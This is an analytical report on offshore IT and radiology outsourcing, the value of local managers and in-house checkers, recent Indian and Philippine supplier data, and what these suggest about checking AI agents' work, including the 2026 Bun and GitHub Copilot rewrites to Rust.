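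Offshore outsourcing contracts with India were worth a total of $105 million in 1990, $5.3 billion in 2000 and $12.2 billion in 2004, according to figures from Dossani cited by Tambe and Hitt. The total grew about 48 percent a year in the 1990s and 23 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, so suppliers found plenty of other work after the Y2K repairs ended.

Better communication let companies send smaller pieces of work abroad. *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices* (Leonardi and Bailey, 2008) describes how American carmakers used to send the entire engineering of a vehicle abroad, because splitting it between countries was too hard. Once engineers worked on digital models, they could send a task that took a few hours. One manager compared sending this work to mailing a bumper for free.

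Companies first moved work that they could describe in rules. *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) gives the examples of simple tax returns, which follow the tax code step by step, and call-centre work, which follows a script. Rules reduce misunderstandings and make the work easy to check, because the client can look at a sample of returns or calls and see whether staff followed the rules. Rules also make work easy to automate. American taxpayers could send a simple return to an accountant in India or buy a program such as TurboTax. Speech recognition began to replace the typing of doctors' dictated notes only a few years after that work started moving to India and the Philippines.

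Work of this kind doesn't need many experts. Leonardi and Bailey note that earlier research often found technical experts in the client's country and far less experienced people abroad. The knowledge hierarchy then spans two countries, and the workers abroad can find answers to many of their questions in written procedures.

In 2006, about 7 percent of the 864 American public companies in Tambe and Hitt's data had their own IT staff in India. In the 2020s, more than half of the multinationals that Raymond and Dillon studied had technical staff there. The samples differ too much to calculate a growth rate, but by the 2020s large companies commonly had offices in India. By 2020, the company in the customer-support study had most of its support staff abroad, mainly in the Philippines.

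### Why local managers mattered

A support worker in Manila who has to ask colleagues in Chicago about every difficult case takes up a lot of their time. In *Organizing Offshoring*, Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2008) added this time to their model of offshoring, along with a layer of local managers who answer the easier questions.

Suppose workers abroad can solve a share *z* of problems, their local manager a share *m* and an expert in the rich country a share *s*. A question takes a fraction *h* of a job's time if it crosses the border and a smaller fraction *k* if it stays in the foreign office. If workers and managers earn what they could produce alone, the expert's income is

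(*s* − *z* − *k*(1 − *z*)*m*) / (*h*(1 − *m*))

The last term in the numerator is the cost of the managers. The denominator is the expert's time per worker, which falls as the managers get better. The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations: *s* = 0.5, *z* = 0.2, *h* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.1.

| What the expert does | Her income |
|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 |
| Leads workers abroad directly | 0.47 |
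| Leads them through local managers who solve 30 percent of problems | 0.49 |
| Leads them through local managers who solve 40 percent | 0.56 |
| The same, but the managers could also run good local firms | 0.49 |

Offshoring is profitable only in the fourth row. Without managers, the expert spends too much time on questions from abroad, and weak managers don't save her enough time. In the last row, questions inside local firms take 0.3 of a job's time. Good managers can then earn 0.83 by leading their own teams, instead of 0.40 by working alone, so the expert can no longer afford to hire them.

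Antràs and colleagues compared 122 countries between 1993 and 2002. Where few people had phones, computers or internet access, a country with 10 percentage points more of its teenagers in secondary school typically received more foreign investment, by about 0.4 percent of GDP. Where access was good, a country with more teenagers in secondary school typically received less, as the model predicts. Primary schooling showed no such pattern. But foreign investment includes car plants and supermarkets, and school enrolment is a crude measure of the supply of managers, so this is only indirect evidence about IT services. In an earlier version, Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) mention Intel's 1996 decision to build a microprocessor plant in Costa Rica, which had highly trained graduates but frequent bottlenecks in its phone and electricity services.

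These managers did part of a company's checking. They caught routine mistakes in the low-wage country and passed only the harder cases to the client's country.

### Which jobs moved

Blinder's *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2009) is one of the best-known attempts to identify the American jobs that could go abroad. As Tambe and Hitt explain, Blinder scored occupations from 1 to 100, giving low scores to jobs that required a lot of personal contact with people in the United States or work on objects there. He considered jobs that scored at least 75 to be highly offshorable in the long run. Tambe and Hitt paired his scores with job counts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

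| Occupation | Blinder's score | Thousands of jobs, 2001 | Thousands of jobs, 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 100 | 405 | 296 | −27% |
| Computer programmers | 100 | 502 | 396 | −21% |
| Systems analysts | 92 | 448 | 446 | −0.4% |
| Database administrators | 75 | 104 | 110 | +5% |
| Systems software engineers | 74 | 262 | 329 | +26% |
| Application software engineers | 74 | 362 | 473 | +31% |
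| Network administrators | 50 | 126 | 204 | +62% |

The ranking fits well, with higher-scoring occupations doing worse. But the seven occupations together had 2 percent more jobs in 2006 than in 2001. Programmers lost about 106,000 jobs, while the two kinds of software engineer gained about 178,000, though some of the new engineers may have been programmers with a new title. The scores would have been badly wrong as a forecast of total IT job losses in those years.

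This test favors the ranking, because Blinder published the ranking after the period the test covers. That period also included the end of the technology boom, around 2001, and the spread of online forms, which reduced the need for people to type in data.

Tambe and Hitt used the online career histories of about 500,000 American IT workers to study changes inside companies. They counted a job as tradable if it scored at least 92. Between 1995 and 2006, the tradable share of American IT jobs fell from 44 to 36 percent at companies with an IT office in India and rose from 45 to 48 percent at other companies. Offices in other countries had no clear effect. A company's tradable share would fall if it dismissed programmers, but also if it kept them all and hired many network administrators.

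Hourly workers, many of them contractors, made up a smaller share of American IT staff at companies with Indian offices than at companies without them. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 2 to 3 percentage points, or about a sixth of the hourly IT workers the companies with Indian offices would otherwise have had. Contractors did more of the work that could be done abroad, and companies could stop using them without dismissing employees.

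### Why so few scans went to India

In 2006 Levy and Yu counted only about 15 Indian radiologists who read American scans, although journalists often used radiology as proof that offshoring threatened highly educated people. The work looks easy to send abroad by Blinder's criteria, because a radiologist can read a scan without the patient or the machine in the room. An Indian radiologist also probably earned less than $35,000 a year, about an eighth of what an American one did.

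By 2005, about a fifth of American hospitals were paying outside companies to read emergency scans at night. Some of the radiologists lived abroad, but most of those were Americans. They gave a preliminary reading, which doctors used to treat the patient that night. The next morning a radiologist at the hospital read the scan again and signed the report.

To read American scans legally, a radiologist had to complete a US residency, pass the American board examinations, and obtain a licence in the patient's state and permission to practise at the hospital. The New York Times described the state licences as a big obstacle for overseas services, and each hospital's approval required more paperwork. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also did not pay for work done abroad, and Diagnostic Imaging reported that Medicare's rules had long barred final readings outside the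 country.

One Indian company tried to work within these limits by offering fully trained Indian radiologists as "virtual residents". They would do the night-time readings, and American radiologists would check their work in the morning, much as they do with their own trainees. But the company couldn't get malpractice insurance unless an American-certified radiologist reviewed each report before it went out, and it gave up after a few months.

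Even without these rules, India could not have taken over much of the work. It had about 5 radiologists per million people, compared with about 91 in the United States. Only 256 training places a year led to a qualification that foreign clients were likely to accept.

The same company did win some less regulated work, assembling flat scans into three-dimensional images. For about seven months, an American teaching hospital did all of this work itself while the company repeated the night and weekend cases for free. Hospital staff criticised each attempt until they could no longer tell the company's images from their own. Few clients would check a supplier this thoroughly before trusting it, and the hospital could do so only because it still had people who did the job every day.

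Britain and Singapore were more open to having scans read abroad, but they too ended up checking the readings at home. A British contractor sent many public patients' scans to radiologists in Belgium, where some medical terms had different meanings. The misunderstandings led the government to commission an audit. Singapore sent X-rays from two public clinics to India, and results came back the same day instead of after two weeks. After local radiologists objected, the government promised regular random checks.

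### Knowledge that nobody had written down

Engineers at the carmaker that Leonardi and Bailey studied faced no licensing rules. The company opened a centre in India in 2003 to build and run computer simulations, such as crash tests, for its engineers in Mexico and the United States. The Indian engineers had equivalent degrees and knew the software well, so their managers expected them to need little more than the digital files and a short request.

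The work often came back with mistakes. In one case, an engineer modelled a whole vehicle in fine detail for a frontal crash test. An experienced colleague would have known to use fine detail only at the front, because using it everywhere makes the simulation far too slow. Most of the Indian engineers had grown up in families without a car, and one of them built one side of a truck's fuel system and mirrored it, which gave the truck a fuel door on each side.

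Leonardi and Bailey distinguish this kind of knowledge from tacit knowledge because the senders could put it into words but had never needed to. The senders began sending slides with pictures of earlier models and arrows pointing to what mattered. Even so, they had to keep asking about progress and fixing the results.

In logs of 163 tasks, the sending engineer spent an average of about 4.5 hours communicating about each task and 5.5 hours redoing parts of it. The sending engineers had expected the tasks to take about 77 hours each, on average. At the invented wages from the earlier example ($80 an hour at home and $20 abroad), those ten hours would account for about a third of the total cost. The true share was higher, because the American site also employed three coordinators whose hours were not in the logs.

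The coordinators explained the tasks, inspected the results and corrected errors before the American engineers saw them. The Mexican engineers dealt with India directly.

| | Mexico, direct contact | United States, through coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Who explained and repaired the work | The engineers themselves | Mostly the coordinators |
| Engineers' ratings of quality, speed and time saved | Lower | Higher |
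| Average expected length of a task | 126 hours | 50 hours |
| Indian engineers' view | Helpful, because they could ask why | A barrier to learning |

The American engineers thought offshoring was going well because they rarely saw the mistakes. Their managers agreed, and were planning to get rid of the coordinators who checked the work. If good checkers make work look better than it is, a company can easily cut them without realizing it needs them.

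Direct contact took the senders more effort, but it may have been more worthwhile, because the Indian engineers learned by asking their Mexican colleagues why they had built a model a certain way. *Efficacy of R&D Work in Offshore Captive Centers* also found that sharing information between sites worked well when a task was unfamiliar to the foreign office. Dividing such work into self-contained pieces was largely ineffective.

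### Keeping the skill to judge a supplier

A client that hands over all its IT work may lose the people who can tell whether the supplier is doing it well. *Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (Feeny and Willcocks, 1998) combines several studies of IT managers and outsourcing, most of it not offshore, and lists nine capabilities that a company should keep. Several involve choosing suppliers and holding them to their contracts. Others are technical, such as planning the company's systems and fixing faults that each supplier blames on another.

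One energy company had outsourced its entire IT department. A new chief executive, who thought IT was critical to his plans, had to hire a senior manager to rebuild some of it. Companies whose executives had rushed into outsourcing underestimated the work of monitoring a supplier. A defence company that had planned its deal in more detail had sixteen people working on contracts in a single business unit, six of whom did only monitoring.

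Feeny and Willcocks argue that even monitoring a contract requires technical skill and substantial IT experience. They also warn that a supplier has little reason to suggest a cheaper system if that would reduce its revenue. Only a client with its own experts would know the cheaper system existed.

Many of the best people in these roles had started out making the technology work themselves. Feeny and Willcocks expect a company to need only a few such experts once suppliers do the rest of the work, but they leave open how it will train new ones when it no longer does the ordinary work. A later case study, *Implementing Core IS Capabilities* (Willcocks, Feeny and Olson, 2006), stresses the need to plan who will succeed the current leaders. These examples don't show how often companies ran short of capable people.

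### Who lost the training and who gained it

Two senior radiologists, one British and one from Singapore, told Levy and Yu that offshoring could damage training at home, because trainees would have fewer normal cases to learn from if simple spine scans went abroad. A Motorola engineer had made a similar point about software. He argued that countries that did the programming would eventually have their own software architects, because every software architect starts as a programmer. He was responding to people who said that programming would move abroad and the design of large systems would stay in America, as if programmers were bricklayers, who don't become architects.

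These are opinions, and there is little data on American beginners. The fall in programming jobs and the smaller share of hourly workers are consistent with companies having moved entry-level work abroad. In Tambe and Hitt's data for 2006, American IT staff averaged 15.4 years of experience at companies with an Indian office and 12.6 years at others. That could mean companies with Indian offices hired fewer beginners, but the difference could also be due to chance, and those companies were much larger.

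Growth in software engineering, however, gave beginners another way to enter the field. In radiology, people reading scans overseas mostly took night work that small hospitals struggled to staff, and Levy and Yu found no sign that radiologists had lost their jobs in any country that sent scans abroad. Offshoring may have made it harder to become an expert at some American companies, but this evidence doesn't show that it caused a national shortage of experts.

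The evidence that people abroad learned is somewhat better, although it also has gaps. Tasks that Indian engineers received directly from Mexico were two and a half times as long as those from the United States, and longer tasks usually involved more analysis and less routine model-building. Leonardi and Bailey attribute this to learning, but they don't show that the tasks grew over time, so the Mexican engineers may have sent longer tasks from the start.

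Some people became more skilled without getting much better work. At the Indian company that assembled three-dimensional images, fully trained radiologists found the job tedious. The company taught its technicians to do the easier cases, and this training made the technicians attractive to hospitals in Britain and the United States. Even a highly skilled Indian radiologist could not sign a final report for an American hospital without repeating residency there.

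### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI, like an offshore supplier, is easiest to use for work that a client can specify and check. An AI agent given a digital model without an explanation could make the same kind of mistake as the engineer who drew two fuel doors. A client who sees only corrected work will overestimate the supplier or the AI that produced it. Both can also take over the simple cases on which beginners learn.

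When a company sent simple work to Bangalore, somebody there did it and could learn from it, so the world did not necessarily lose a future expert, even if the company's own country did. If an AI agent does the work, no beginner anywhere gets that practice. Better AI models could reduce the need for checking, but they would not give the client anyone who understands the work well enough to check it independently.

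Offshoring was also slower than the spread of AI could be. The 8-point fall in tradable jobs at companies with Indian offices took eleven years. India could add only a few hundred radiologists a year, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent as soon as it has the computing power. With AI, schools, regulators and employers would have less time to notice and address a shortage of trainees.

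Responsibility also works differently with AI. An offshore radiologist could lose her licence for bad work, and a supplier could lose its contract. These threats gave people a reason to be careful even when nobody was checking. A company that sells AI can sign a contract too, but the agent has no licence or career to lose, and the client can enforce the contract only if its own staff notice that the work is wrong.

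## India, the Philippines and other offshore suppliers since 2023

If AI makes engineers in Bangalore and support staff in Manila better at their jobs, offshore suppliers should win more contracts and hire more people. If it does the work itself, suppliers should need fewer people and may have less to sell. Companies might also use AI for routine work and send more of their expert work abroad, in which case suppliers should add senior jobs even if junior ones disappear.

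So far, India's largest suppliers are selling slightly more work, at lower prices, with about the same number of people.

### Revenue and headcount in India

India's IT industry earns about $315 billion a year, according to Sai Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts*, a Reuters report. From April to June 2026, revenue grew by 1 to 3 percent at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro. Two smaller rivals, Persistent Systems and Coforge, grew by 16 percent and about a third, respectively.

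ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026) reports that HCLTech's revenue for the same quarter rose 13.9 percent, but that figure is in rupees. The Reuters figures seem to be in dollars, so a weaker rupee probably explains most of the difference. The rating agency Crisil expects revenue and headcount to keep growing slowly into the next financial year, according to Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

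The table shows how the combined headcount of the top five suppliers (those four large firms and Tech Mahindra) has changed.

| Period | Change in headcount |
|---|---|
| April 2024 – March 2025 | +12,718 |
| April – December 2025 | +17 |
| January – March 2026 | about −7,000 |
| April – September 2026 | +16,055 |

The first figure comes from IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* and the second from People Matters. The third is the difference between the second and the full-year fall of 6,981 reported in Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset*. IANS puts the full-year fall at 7,389, and using that number would change the third figure by about 400.

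TCS caused most of the decline. Reports of its cuts range from 12,000 to nearly 26,000 people, partly because they measure different things. TCS planned to lay off about 2 percent of its staff, or roughly 12,000 people. Its headcount fell by 25,816 between April and December 2025, but that net change also includes people who resigned and weren't replaced.

Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) has the latest figures. From July to September, TCS added 4,258 people, Infosys 4,480 and Tech Mahindra 1,928. HCLTech also added staff, after losing 3,292 people in the previous quarter, while Wipro's headcount fell.

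A day earlier, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi had published *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026* (2026). Both reports could be right. The 16,055 figure is the net change in all staff at five companies since April. The 3 percent figure, from the staffing firm Xpheno, covers IT and engineering staff at leading technology companies in 2026.

The figures differ partly because they start from different months. If the count starts in January, the top five gained about 9,000 people instead of 16,055. But they employ more than a million, so a 3 percent fall would mean losing over 30,000. The rest of the gap must come from which companies and staff Xpheno counts, or from errors in one of the figures.

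In the Business Standard article, Neeti Sharma of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital says that IT hiring has fallen by 3 percent. This figure is easy to confuse with Xpheno's 3 percent, but a company that hires 3 percent fewer people can still grow if few leave.

The 16,055 may also be too high. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, puts the net addition at 11,000 to 12,000 in the same article. Even 16,055 is less than 2 percent of the top five's workforce, and some of it makes up for earlier losses. The published figures imply a gain of about 6,000 over the whole year to September 2026.

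### Which workers suppliers want

New graduates account for most of the recent increase. UnearthInsight estimates that the top five took on 12,000 to 13,000 of them between April and September, which would mean the number of experienced staff hardly changed. Infosys hired 8,000 and is aiming for 20,000 by March 2027. TCS expects to hire 25,000, well below its earlier intakes. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October but plans to at least match last year's 7,500.

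In American payroll data, beginners in jobs exposed to AI have fared worst. But in India, Sharma says that layoffs exceed replacement hiring particularly among people with 5 to 12 years of experience. These workers maintain software, test it by hand, look after servers or answer routine support requests. People Matters reports that more than 12,000 of those who left TCS were middle or senior managers. Local managers used to make offshoring worthwhile by answering their staff's easier questions, and AI can now answer many of those.

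Beginners are also at risk. V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that the big suppliers no longer need large numbers of entry-level engineers because coding agents can do basic programming. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported that demand for technology work in India rose 10 percent in the year to August 2026, while entry-level IT openings fell.

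Suppliers still want experienced people for other kinds of work. Sharma estimates that hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16 percent a year. In September, nearly 60 percent of 57,000 open IT services jobs were for mid-senior or senior staff, according to Business Standard's *IT services hiring demand hits 18-month high in September* (2026). Long experience may therefore be losing value to employers in manual software testing but gaining value in cybersecurity.

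Job openings are a shaky guide to AI's effects, though, because they rise and fall faster than AI's abilities change. September's figure was an 18-month high for IT services. Three months earlier, openings across Indian technology had fallen 14 percent in a month to a 28-month low, according to The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026).

### Paying for results instead of hours

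Suppliers traditionally charged for staff hours or a fixed price per project. They are now moving towards contracts that pay for results (Malik, 2026, *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*). For example, a client might pay for each invoice processed, regardless of how many people processed it.

Some invented figures show why both sides want to change the contract. A supplier spends 10,000 hours a year maintaining a client's payroll software, charging $30 an hour and paying its staff $20. AI then cuts the hours needed by 30 percent. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

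| Contract | Client pays | Staff cost | Supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, before AI | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| By the hour, with AI | $210,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| For results, same price as before | $300,000 | $140,000 | $160,000 |
| For results, cost saving split equally | $270,000 | $140,000 | $130,000 |
| For results, price cut by 25 percent | $225,000 | $140,000 | $85,000 |

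Under an hourly contract, the supplier earns less when it works faster, so it has little reason to use AI unless the client insists. A contract that pays for results gives it a reason, but clients know that the supplier keeps the whole saving if the price stays the same.

Suppliers and clients are dividing the gain from AI in several ways, according to Sai Ishwarbharath B and colleagues. Cognizant agreed in February 2026 to share AI-related savings with Daimler Truck. HCLTech agreed to work for the German utility E.ON for a year without payment, after which its pay will depend on efficiency gains and other results. Unnamed people familiar with the two deals described their terms. At TCS, payment now depends on results in about 80 percent of contracts for finance, human resources and other business services, roughly double the share in late 2023.

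Many clients ask for a lower price. Persistent's chief executive said that clients wanted the same work faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. In *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, Dhruvaraj (2026) reports that clients are increasingly revisiting contracts before they expire because AI has reduced the time and staff that the work needs. Other clients stop paying a supplier and use AI to do the work themselves.

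A contract for results also moves risk to the supplier. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, said that some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices based on them. If the supplier in the example promised a 70 percent price cut but AI saved only half the hours, it would be paid $90,000 for work that cost it $100,000. Joshi said his company had refused to take such risks, and Infosys said it had walked away from unprofitable contracts, though both companies have an interest in making their competitors look reckless.

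### How much prices have fallen

Nobody publishes the average price of offshore IT work, so the available figures are estimates. The broker Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce Indian suppliers' revenue by 3 to 4 percent in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). It estimates that clients' AI-related savings are 25 to 40 percent, compared with the discounts of 15 to 25 percent that suppliers usually gave at renewal before AI. Nomura is not a neutral observer, because brokers earn money when investors trade shares.

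Nomura's two estimates can be consistent because most contracts last for years. If a quarter of contracts came up for renewal each year, and clients got discounts 10 to 15 percentage points larger than before, suppliers would lose an extra 2.5 to 3.75 percent of revenue a year. The losses would come sooner if many clients renegotiated their contracts early.

Nomura expects the pricing pressure to begin easing within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already had one round of price cuts. Another broker, Systematix, expects the pressure to get worse before new AI projects offset it, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Nomura's argument depends on clients not asking for a second round of cuts, but if AI agents keep improving, a client that got 30 percent off in 2025 has good reason to ask again in 2027.

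AI also brings suppliers new work. Nomura estimates that AI-related business accounts for about 10 percent of their sales and could reach 15 to 20 percent by March 2028. TCS says new work has so far offset AI's effect on its revenue.

Clients appear to be buying more work. Vasu puts the industry's revenue growth at 2 to 4 percent. If prices would otherwise have stayed flat but are 3 to 4 percent lower, the amount of work rose by about 5 to 8 percent. The top five's headcount grew by less than 1 percent over the year to September, so each employee seems to be producing more. This calculation is rough because it applies industry-wide estimates to five firms and ignores subcontractors.

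### Multinationals' own offices in India

Companies can also send work to their own offices in India, as the carmaker did with its crash simulations. These offices, which the industry now calls *global capability centres*, do engineering and research as well as accounts and customer support.

These centres may explain why employment in the whole industry grew while the top five firms shrank. Figures from Nasscom, India's technology trade association, show total headcount rising by about 135,000, to 5.9 million, around the time that the top five lost about 7,000, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26*. Multibagg AI, a stock-market website, attributes most of the growth to multinationals' centres, which took on a wider range of work for the third year in a row. The website relies partly on social media posts, so it is weak evidence about what the new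 staff do.

If a London bank moves maintenance of its payments software from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys loses revenue and possibly staff, but the work stays in India. Infosys's accounts would look much the same if an AI agent had taken over the work. Nomura expects some multinationals to sell their Indian centres to suppliers over the next one to two years, which would raise the suppliers' headcount without moving any work to another country.

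The centres cut jobs too. Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) counted more than 18,000 technology jobs cut in India that year, some of them at global companies. That is about 0.3 percent of the industry's workforce, without subtracting new hiring.

Multinationals were expanding their centres in India before AI agents became useful, and lower wages would give them a reason to do so even without AI. The growth of these centres is therefore stronger evidence that skilled work is moving abroad than that AI is the cause.

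### Contact centres in the Philippines

The Philippines depends more on customer service than India does, so AI that can hold a conversation threatens a larger share of its offshore work. The industry's trade association, IBPAP, counted about 1.8 million jobs at the end of 2024, mostly in contact centres. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so this figure is only a baseline for measuring their effect.

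Even AI that only assists workers could reduce the need for staff. If it made them 15 percent faster, as in the customer-support study, a company could solve the same number of problems in 13 percent fewer hours. To keep everyone busy, the company would have to find more work, for instance by winning contracts from more expensive countries.

Sharma says layoffs in India exceed replacement hiring in areas such as routine technical support, much of which resembles the work of contact centres in Manila. But dealing with angry callers, making sales and handling complicated insurance claims may be harder to automate than resetting passwords, so the Philippine industry could lose staff more slowly than India's.

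The work could also change without affecting employment totals. In Africa, some people contracted as customer service representatives also label data and moderate content (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, 2026). If the same is true in Manila, a contact centre could keep all its staff while a growing share of them worked on AI systems instead of answering customers.

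### New work training AI

AI companies need people to label images and text, judge what models produce and remove harmful material, and much of this work is done offshore. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 companies that do it, ten of which currently operate in Africa, across 43 countries. Their clients are mainly in North America and Europe. A Time magazine investigation cited in the study reported that one company, Sama, paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and classify disturbing material used to train ChatGPT's systems.

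Pidoux and colleagues also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less. (The paper gives 42, apparently leaving out the five who earned under $100.) Average earnings in Kenya are about $590 a month. Of the 63 who described their contracts, 15 had contracts shorter than three months and 7 had no contract. About 61 percent said they worked more than eight hours a day.

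These figures probably don't represent the whole industry. The African Content Moderators Union helped write the study and sent the survey to its own contacts, and 83 percent of respondents were unemployed when they answered. People who have lost a job may be more willing to criticise it, although they may also be freer to tell the truth.

All the union members who worked on the study have university degrees, in subjects such as psychology and international relations. Pidoux and colleagues argue that companies hire graduates for work they treat as low-skilled, and that they go to Africa more for low wages than for skill. Moderation does require skill, because a moderator has to understand a post's language and context to tell a threat from a joke. But Nairobi has no shortage of graduates who need jobs, so moderators earn little extra for that skill.

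This work also differs from ordinary offshoring because it may help to automate itself. Companies use moderators' decisions to train systems that detect harmful material. They will still need people for new kinds of content and for languages that the systems handle badly, but a worker who labels the same kind of image every day may lose the job once the model can do it.

### American visas and proposed laws

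American visa policy affects where suppliers put their staff. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to bring skilled foreign workers to the United States. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that tougher visa policies had led Indian suppliers to hire more people locally, and that some were spending much more on subcontractors, who aren't included in the suppliers' headcounts.

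Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 target offshoring. The HIRE Act would charge American companies a 25 percent tax on payments for foreign work that benefits American consumers. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would bar companies that move call centres abroad from some federal grants and loans, and would let callers ask for a person in the United States. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them.

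A tax on foreign labour might not bring much work back to American workers. A company that stopped using a call centre in Manila could hire people in Ohio or use AI agents, and the tax would make both options cheaper relative to the call centre.

### Better competitors, or fewer jobs

AI seems to have made some offshore suppliers more competitive, mostly against each other. Companies with 300,000 employees used to have an advantage in winning large contracts because they could quickly put hundreds of people on a project. Persistent says AI now helps it win larger deals. Analysts also credit mid-sized firms with flexible prices and a willingness to send senior people quickly. Smaller suppliers can gain on larger ones in these ways without workers in India having caught up with workers in the United States.

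The evidence is better that AI is replacing some offshore workers in routine jobs. In software maintenance, manual testing and basic support, prices are falling, employers are laying people off, and clients say they are taking some tasks back. Those clients don't seem to be giving many of the tasks to Americans. Employment in the American information sector fell to 2.74 million in September, its lowest since 2015 and 120,000 below a year earlier, according to Kumar's *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015*. But that figure counts workers by their employer's industry, so it leaves out programmers at banks and retailers, who might be doing some of the work.

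Suppliers also face pressures other than AI. Nomura lists an uncertain world economy, high energy prices and clients' reluctance to spend, any of which could reduce routine work. A recession alone would not explain why clients cite AI when they ask for a 25 percent discount, but some clients may have wanted to pay less anyway and used AI as a convenient argument.

The growth of multinationals' centres and the demand for senior engineers fit the idea that expert work is moving abroad. Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* describes a similar change at Infosys, whose annual report says work is shifting from writing code to supervising systems and checking results. The two-country model predicts this move up into problem-solving when AI agents are still basic. But a company's description of its strategy is weak evidence, and the company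 may need senior people because it has stopped replacing juniors.

The same company can also replace offshore workers with AI and move expert work offshore. Suppose a bank ends a contract that employed 200 software testers at Wipro, uses AI agents for most of the testing, and hires 50 engineers at its own office in Pune. India would lose 200 jobs and gain 50 better ones, but Wipro's accounts would show only the lost work.

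## Who can still check the work

A bank that replaces its software testers with AI agents still needs someone who can tell whether the agents tested the right things. Checking is a separate skill with several parts. If an agent drafts a lease for a shop, the lawyer who checks it has to know what a sound lease looks like to tell a normal rent clause from a bad one. She also has to notice that the draft has no clause on who pays if the roof leaks, which is harder because nothing on the page is wrong. Then she has to write the missing clause.

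How much of this needs an expert depends on the work. The table gives a rough ordering, starting with the cheapest work to check.

| Work | What shows whether it is right | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a program to another programming language | The old program's tests | Minutes or hours |
| Monthly accounts | The bank statements | Days |
| A translated contract | A second person who knows both languages and the law | Days of expert time |
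| The design of a new program | Whether people can still change it without breaking it | Months or years |
| Pension advice | What the client has to live on in old age | Decades |

Even after decades, one client's pension is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because good advice can turn out badly if markets fall. In the top rows of the table, by contrast, someone has already decided the right answer, and the checker only has to compare the work with it.

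### Two rewrites in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator used AI agents to convert 535,496 lines of Bun's own code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents cost about $165,000 at list prices. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far faster than anyone could read.

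Most of the checking was automatic. Bun already had about 60,000 tests in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version, and he deleted or skipped none. Before that, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They didn't see the author's reasoning and were told to look for ways the code could be wrong. In one case they noticed a function that looked plausible and had compiled without errors but would free the same memory twice.

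Sumner mainly supervised the process. He checked that the tests were running, read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, and changed the agents' instructions when a fault recurred. For example, agents kept writing long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of explanation.

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 new faults and had fixed them all. One came from a temporary number that an agent left in place. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. Presumably no test used that many files. Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but the figure includes only faults that somebody noticed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

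Sumner spent a year writing the first version of Bun himself, before AI could help him. That experience is probably a large part of why he could supervise the agents so closely.

GitHub's rewrite took longer and involved more people. Over about 14.5 weeks, the company moved the program behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents. GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub led the work but his colleagues reviewed it. Jovanović also says that no human read all of the code.

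GitHub's team could hardly have read all the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests. If those contained all the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each. One person reading 400 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read it all once. So the team also relied heavily on automated tests.

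A person checking a program may not need to know the language it's written in if they can compare it against an old version. The engineer Danjou released a program in Rust, a language he can't write. His team was replacing a working Python program, so they could run both versions side by side and look for differences. They also split the work into pieces of a few hundred lines, small enough to review in one sitting. Agents could have written all the code in a few days, but with review the project took weeks.

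Engineers building new software have no old version to check it against. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers whose agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months, starting from an empty project. The engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per person per day. They had to decide what the program should do and check that it did it, and that pace leaves little time for either.

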